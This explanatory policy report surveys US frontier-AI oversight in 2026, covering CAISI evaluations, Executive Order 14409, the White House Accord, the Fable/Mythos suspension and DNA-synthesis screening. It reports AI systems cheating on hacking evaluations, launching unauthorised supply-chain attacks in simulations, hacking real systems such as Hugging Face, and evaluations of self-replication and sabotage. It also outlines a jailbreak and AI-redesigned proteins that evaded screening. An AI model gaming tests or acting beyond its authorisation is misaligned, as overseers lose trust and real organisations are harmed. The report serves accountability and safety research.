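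Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets evaluators test what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards, which is hard to learn from the finished product because it refuses many dangerous requests. Testing how well the safeguards work requires the version that the public will use.

The evaluators then set the model tasks, two of which are described in detail in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far it gets towards turning each into a working attack. The most capable models gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, did not gain full control on any. The other task, The Last Ones, is a simulated company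 network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model works alone, within a limit of 100 million tokens. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 averaged step 17, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Results like these can overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. The simulated network has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to attack. But AISI has found that models score higher when evaluators raise the limit on computing effort, so a tight limit understates what they can do. It also found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations, so evaluators need to check a high score against the record of what the model did.

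Chemistry needs a different sort of test, because it would be unsafe to have a model practise making a nerve agent. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark developed with the centre under an agreement dating from February 2025. It has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, all with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models averaged 50% accuracy and the best reached about 67%. The models' judgement was more troubling than their knowledge, because they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

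DualChem is meant to help measure uplift, or how much a model helps a person beyond what they already know. A correct answer is only indirect evidence of uplift, since a novice may fail at the laboratory bench even with perfect instructions. The centre is working on this problem and in November 2026 issued draft guidance on running uplift tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), inviting comments until 22 February.

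After the tests, the findings go to specialists from other agencies and to the developer. The specialists take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on national security risks, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. The developer receives information meant to encourage what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". For the separate hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share results with developers, according to Senator Budd's letter of June 2026.

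The developer then decides what to do. CAISI cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. No one in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. The officials expected CAISI to keep testing and share its results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, says the pause came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.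 A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

The centre still published some work after the order. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared six weeks later, on 23 July, and the draft guidance on uplift in November. Scale could release DualChem itself. ABC News was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstated the change. Less had disappeared than that suggests, and some of it had gone earlier.

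One loss was the political testing that the White House had asked for. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had already omitted them in May, before the order. The other loss was any full account of an American model before its release. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes the joint reports of late 2024, but the later model evaluations seem to concern Chinese systems, with American ones included for comparison. If so, publication of such reports on American models stopped well over a year before it was banned.

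Jake Taylor, who set up the centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves, and that safety benchmarks must be public and understandable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI wants government evaluators to keep their questions secret so that models cannot learn the tests. An agency can reconcile these positions by keeping its questions secret while publishing its method, the models it tested and their scores, as CAISI did with PortBench.

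### Directors, money and the White House

The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, but the White House removed him four days later. According to Transformer, observers partly attributed this to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

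CAISI also has little money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations told House appropriators that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI research and measurement and $10 million for CAISI. The signatories asked for more, mostly arguing that it would help America keep its lead. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. This difference explains why one account puts the British institute's funding at about eight times the centre's and another at almost six times. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. Bills to establish the centre in law would raise its budget, but none had become law by the time of the second renaming.

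That renaming followed Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say AI. Unlike Lutnick's renaming the year before, this one seems to have brought no new duties, and the draft guidance on uplift would have had the same content with "AI" in its title.

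The change in who directs the staff matters more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

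A reasonable argument for the move is that technical staff have a better chance of being heard, and perhaps of getting a larger budget, if they work in the same building as the people making decisions about AI models. CAISI seems to have run its own tests days before the administration made Anthropic suspend Mythos and Fable in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, in which CAISI played only a marginal role.

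Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute the findings in deference to the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The worry is fair, though the centre already had little independence. Being a unit of the Commerce Department had not prevented the White House from removing Burns, or Cairncross and others from stopping the reports. Under the new arrangement, Cairncross also helps supervise the people who would publish the findings.

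### Britain's institute kept publishing

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. If a security label by itself led to secrecy or a narrower agenda, it should have done so in Britain too.

AISI continued to test how models behave, the part of the safety agenda most at odds with a strict definition of security. In April 2025, two months after the change, it released RepliBench, a benchmark for whether a model can copy itself to other machines. A year later it reported on whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also disclosed a serious failure of its own, in which AI agents in a routine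 hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Companies have also cooperated with AISI. In 2025 it signed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers, among other things, monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It announced another with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own.

The comparison is imperfect, because AISI has far more money and the British government has fewer domestic frontier developers to embarrass. But it weakens one defence of the American halt, that public reports would help attackers. AISI published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and in its July account of how far open models trail closed ones, it described those two as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If careful public reports on such models help attackers, the British reports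 had already helped them. Washington may have had classified findings to protect, but that would justify withholding particular details, not whole reports.

### The survival tests

The American programme survived on the first test, which is whether it does the same work. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it tests and studies frontier models as it always has, and it now does so for more companies. It also binds companies as little as it did in 2024, because taking part is still voluntary.

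It is harder to say whether the centre's testing covers the same risks. Its public work in 2025 and 2026 deals with hacking, chemistry, hijacked agents and general ability. It probably also examines how models behave unprompted, since Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, remains its head of AI safety. But there is no American counterpart to the British reports on sabotage and self-replication, so outsiders can't confirm this.

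The programme does worse on resources. Even if its funding had held steady, a budget of $10 million or $15 million would now have to cover five developers, their much more capable models and a series of Chinese models, while experienced staff are leaving. It fails on publication, because readers can no longer look up what federal testers found in OpenAI's newest model, as they could two years earlier, in December 2024.

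This record supports the view that testing continued under another name more than the view that it stopped. It offers less support for the idea that testing alone makes models safer, because the tests matter only if somebody acts on the results.

### What would show that testing affects releases

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it can hold back a model, but it is unclear how much its testers influenced the decisions. PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) described the administration's intervention as unprecedented, and Semafor reported that OpenAI's next model was to go only to users the government approved. Officials did not publish a test result that explained either decision.

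Better evidence would come from the system cards that developers publish with new models, which describe how each model was tested and what problems were found. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, its findings may have been classified, or the companies may have agreed not to mention them. A short public log would settle much of this by recording when CAISI received each model, when it reported back, what kind of flaw it found and whether the developer fixed it before release. The log could leave out details that would help an attacker.

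A harder case for the voluntary system would be a serious finding a few days before a planned launch. The system would show some strength if the company postponed the launch or explained to the testers why it would not. The White House settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests in August but did not at first say how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

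## The voluntary federal reviews that returned in 2026

Trump signed an order on AI on 2 June 2026, less than seventeen months after revoking Biden's. It asks developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before they give anyone else early access, but developers may refuse. By the end of the year the administration had added an unpublished testing framework, a one-page accord with six companies, and deadlines for those companies to hire outside auditors. It had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, using a power that did not come from the June order.

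### Why the White House changed course

The change began with Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at exploiting software flaws alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. A former White House staffer who contributed to the AI Action Plan writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that some officials and their outside allies had spent the previous year playing down the risks of frontier models or ignoring them, and sometimes mocked them. A draft executive order that leaked during that time dismissed AI's potential for catastrophe as a "purely speculative suspicion". The staffer had argued the opposite inside the White House and is hardly a neutral witness, but the wording of the draft supports this account.

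Mythos was harder to dismiss because officials could worry about it without a theory of how AI might go wrong. Any criminal or hostile government could use a model that finds and exploits flaws in common software. Defenders could use the same model to find and repair the flaws first, so early access was valuable even to people who cared mainly about staying ahead of China. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises both stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership in AI.

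Trump signed the order weeks before the public learned that AI agents had broken into real systems, so those incidents' disclosure cannot explain it. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and more cases followed, including one revealed by Anthropic that CBS News (2026) described as the fourth of its kind. These disclosures do help explain the accord Trump signed with the companies in late September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The order deals with what people might do with a model, and the accord adds what a model might do by itself.

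### The draft that Trump would not sign

Trump had turned down a stricter version in May that would have given the government 90 days with a model. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 22 May, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). PPC Land cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who says Trump was due to sign it in late May but held off after industry figures, including David Sacks, objected. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump postponed the ceremony because he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological edge.

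The order Trump signed less than two weeks later cut the 90-day period to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes that cut as the main difference between the two versions. Both included a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Trump's worry about the 90-day window was reasonable but probably exaggerated. In May, CAISI had estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. Delaying every release by a full 90 days would use up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day delay would use up about an eighth. But developers could submit a model for review while they were still preparing to launch it, and they could train the next one during the review, so the real loss would be smaller than these fractions suggest.

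### What Executive Order 14409 says

Section 3, the central part of the order, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The departments also had to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

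The order contains no compute threshold. Officials are meant to measure the dangerous ability directly, so a model that hacks well enough would qualify regardless of its size. Because the test is secret, a developer cannot predict whether its model will qualify.

The order is ambiguous about who decides. It directs the three departments to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. NIST, whose testing centre had examined frontier models since 2024, has only a consulting role here, and the order does not name the centre.

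For a developer that takes part, the process has three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect the developer during this time.
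3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the partners receive the model, which the public may get much later or not at all. News reports, including Newsday's, often describe it as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the agencies a single weekend would still be within the order's terms.

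Early access for partners is meant to give defenders a head start, so that a power company, for example, could search its own systems for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Section 2 extends this to organisations that could not easily pay for such work. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse, in which companies and agencies coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches to send out first. The order provides no new money for this work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

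Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether abroad or in the United States. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell who was a foreign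 national, but kept its other models online. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the reasons for the directive comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

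Anthropic also said that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring. It argued that no developer could release any model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

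Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, and officials published no evidence that would let anyone check its account. The quick reversal is consistent with that account, but also with a real weakness that the company fixed in the meantime.

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The administration had just refused to create such a process. It then used an export power to stop a model, without giving the company detailed reasons or setting a public standard that the next developer could try to meet.

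The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect the industry's compliance. The suspension could push developers towards the voluntary review, since a company that has already shown officials its model is less likely to surprise them. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch, and that did not prevent the suspension. Other developers may conclude that cooperation does little to protect them, or that officials will use what they learn against them.

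### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The rules stayed private, and smaller developers were unhappy about that (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 10 September, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework.

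The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but does not classify the framework, which weakens the security argument for withholding the framework. Attackers would gain very little from learning how a company applies for a review, how long the agencies keep a model, or how a hospital becomes a trusted partner. A small developer needs that information to decide whether to volunteer.

In September, a coalition called for the public release of the White House AI framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that members of Congress need to see the framework while they write their own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee how the government reviews models. By then, at the administration's request, CAISI had stopped publishing reports on models, so outsiders could read neither the procedure nor the results.

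### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document at the White House. The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign. Basu calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes more of the text and gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

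Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
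- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and oversee the repairs.

Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. The accord covers much more of the older safety agenda than Executive Order 14409, which mentions neither alignment nor biological weapons. The clause on unintended hacking reads like a direct response to the summer's incidents.

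It is unclear whether these layers would have prevented the incidents. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, and executives might have dismissed another internal team's warnings too. The board committee looks more useful because the team and the auditors could report to it as well as to the executives. Its usefulness would depend heavily on how independent its members were, and a single page leaves little room to define that.

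Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Rugaber and colleagues, he suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The reported text includes no penalty for a company that breaks its word and names no official who could impose one. It says only that it may "make sense to codify" the steps later. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this as a declaration that the job was done.

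The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after a meeting with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that agreed the dates.

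The timetable makes the promises easier to check, since each company will either have an auditor by January or not. But Stan points out that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could hire a firm on 31 December and keep every dated promise without anyone completing an audit in 2027.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Trump signed another order the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It introduces "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a new term for AI in everything from websites to policy documents, which is why Clayton's task force is called the Super Intelligence Force.

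AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Giella reports that the order instead gives the term federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. A program that sorts job applications therefore counts as Super Intelligence. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

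The order does not change the wording of statutes, and others have declined to follow it. Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for frontier models at or near that level of ability. The change does not affect which models anyone tests. Its main drawback is confusion, because a mention of the risks of superintelligence in a federal document may now refer to either an ordinary program or an extremely dangerous system.

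### How the order compares with Biden's

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Who could set the threshold | The Commerce Department | Three departments and the NSA director |
| What developers provide | Training plans, security measures and their own test results | Access to the model |
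| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Model risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; evading human control | Hacking |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, with an express refusal to create a licence |

Biden's order never gave officials the models themselves, which they got only through the AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements. The 2026 order extends that voluntary access to the NSA and other security agencies, but does not bring back the duty to report under Biden's order. PPC Land is therefore half right to describe the new order as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished, a description it bases on both orders sharing the idea that the government should see powerful models before the public does.

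Officials can test a participating developer's model directly instead of relying on the company's description of it. But they may learn nothing if a developer does not take part, whereas under the old duty they would at least have known that a very large training run was under way.

### Who checks the NSA and the companies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies would catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and its developer would never have to consider a review.

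The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The proposal takes account of the objections that few organisations understand hacking as well as the NSA does and that wider access to the benchmark would make leaks more likely. The centres already do classified work and do not depend on money from AI developers, and government officials would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take money and time, which is short when a review lasts at most 30 days. But the assessors could avoid most of the delay by examining the benchmark before any model arrived.

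The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful hacking tool is valuable and potentially dangerous. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for these partners, which seems unlikely to do harm.

Critics also object that the order covers only cyber risk. The order's defenders can answer that hacking was the danger officials had seen, that it is comparatively easy to measure, and that CAISI's separate agreements and the accord deal with other threats. This is a fair defence of starting with cybersecurity, but it is less convincing after the attack on Hugging Face, because a hacking benchmark does not show whether a model will attack unprompted. The accord leaves that question to the companies and the auditors they hire.

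Nobody is in charge of enforcing either document. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the reviews are too short. Companies may hesitate to take part because officials may ask probing questions about how a model works and what data went into it, and a government store of such details would be a target for hackers.

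Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw more merit in the accord. He told the Associated Press that it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom developers need to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety methods. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

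Supporters of the voluntary approach can add that the government has more power than the documents suggest. Its directive to Anthropic showed every developer that it can take a model off the market within hours. But this threat encourages good behaviour only if companies can tell what would trigger it, and Anthropic says it received no specific explanation. Developers have no published rule to follow if they want to avoid the same treatment, and no particular reason to expect a similar directive if they neglect their audits.

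## Biosecurity rules against AI-enabled biological harm

Executive Order 14409 deals only with hacking. The main federal rule against the biological misuse of AI applies to companies that make DNA to order rather than AI developers. On 5 November 2026 the White House told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer. The policy is stricter than the Biden framework it replaced, but it came 15 months late and does not cover buyers who use private money.

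### The model and the DNA supplier

A person who wanted to use AI to cause an outbreak would need advice and then physical material, and policy can target either. The advice might come from a general-purpose chatbot, which can explain published biology and help plan laboratory work, or from a biological design tool, a specialised model that is trained on genetic or protein data and proposes new sequences. Developers' safeguards and the federal testing centre's voluntary evaluations address the advice stage.

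Biologists get synthetic DNA largely by ordering it online from commercial suppliers, though some now own benchtop synthesisers that make it in their own laboratories. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, and reports that researchers still consider it the key place to stop misuse.

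A check on suppliers works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a restricted model, a freely downloadable one or a textbook. But it can't prevent harm that doesn't require ordered DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, worries that the new policy concentrates on synthesis when scientists have many other ways to alter DNA (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a Science news report).

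The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI evaluate the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, and that government agencies build AI into a standard screening system.

### How much models help novices

The best public evidence on laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from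 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

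The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and people with AI models got further at 21 of them. Those with models who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

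*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts without models on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

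These results are consistent with each other if models are better at supplying knowledge than the manual skill and judgement that laboratory work requires. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues struggled most where they needed accurate answers specific to their task, and the models often gave wrong ones. Frontier models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial probably understates what current models could do.

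The case for checking DNA orders holds even if AI has only a small effect. In the trial, a few novices finished the core tasks without AI. If models raise that number, more people will reach the point of needing material, and supplier checks will become more valuable.

### Synthesis screening step by step

DNA and RNA are chains of units called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A customer sends the supplier a string of these letters, and the supplier makes the molecule. Screening adds several steps:

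1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. If the software finds a match, a specialist judges whether it is a real concern. Many matches are innocent, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order.
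4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, and reports suspicious cases to the authorities.
5. The supplier keeps a record, so that investigators can later find out who bought what.

The customer check matters because a sequence that is routine for a vaccine laboratory can be alarming when the buyer has no known employer. Even if the earlier steps fail, records may deter a buyer who expects investigators to trace the purchase.

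A rule also needs a minimum length, below which suppliers do not have to check a sequence. There are four possible letters at each position, so a sequence of 50 nucleotides has 4^50, or about 10^30, possible forms. An exact match at that length is very unlikely to occur by chance. But related organisms share many short stretches, so a lower minimum covers more orders and also produces more false alarms, each of which takes a specialist's time. The American rules have moved from 200 nucleotides towards 50.

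### Screening software and AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. It may miss proteins proposed by biological design tools, which can have unfamiliar sequences but might still work like a known threat.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on fixes, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to keep their original function, though some still got through. Because the team did not make the proteins, the study does not show how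 many of the missed ones would have worked.

A follow-up tested four of the repaired tools on smaller pieces of such proteins. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and that upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. He still considers it urgent to develop methods that do not depend on comparing sequences.

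Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, has similar doubts. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to be screening orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out these goals, but also warns that AI agents and new laboratory techniques could make screening less robust than Sentinel Bio had hoped, in which case it would shift its effort elsewhere. A regulator would therefore need to keep retesting screening software, because a tool that passed two years ago may miss new designs.

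### The 2024 framework and its half-finished start

Nucleic acid screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government published its first guidance in 2010 as a "best practice", according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

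The Biden administration set the first real requirement with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The framework carried out an instruction in Executive Order 14110, and the announcement said that it "helps manage the risks of AI". It bound buyers with federal life-science funding, not suppliers, but a supplier that ignored it would lose those customers.

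According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the buying rule was to take effect in two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would have to check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more and verify the legitimacy of any customer whose order was flagged. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50 nucleotides, and the checks would extend to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that manufacturers were also meant to build screening into benchtop machines.

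No official figure shows how much of the market this covered. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. The rest are not necessarily safer, since by another estimate about 25% of the research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding.

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not mention the framework, but Mehta and Hopkins note that it put the framework's standing in doubt. The framework's first stage was due to begin three months later. Nine days after that date, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

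### The May 2025 order and its deadlines

The new instruction came in the White House's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, dated 5 May 2025. The order doesn't mention AI. Most of it concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for example by helping a disease spread. Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing such work with too little oversight and of funding risky research in China.

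On screening, it asked for a "commonsense approach" to encourage suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" checks. It also went beyond the Biden framework by asking for a plan to extend screening to buyers without federal funding. The White House missed the deadlines for replacing both Biden policies, and the plan for privately funded work was still unfinished well after its own deadline.

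| Task in the order | Due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
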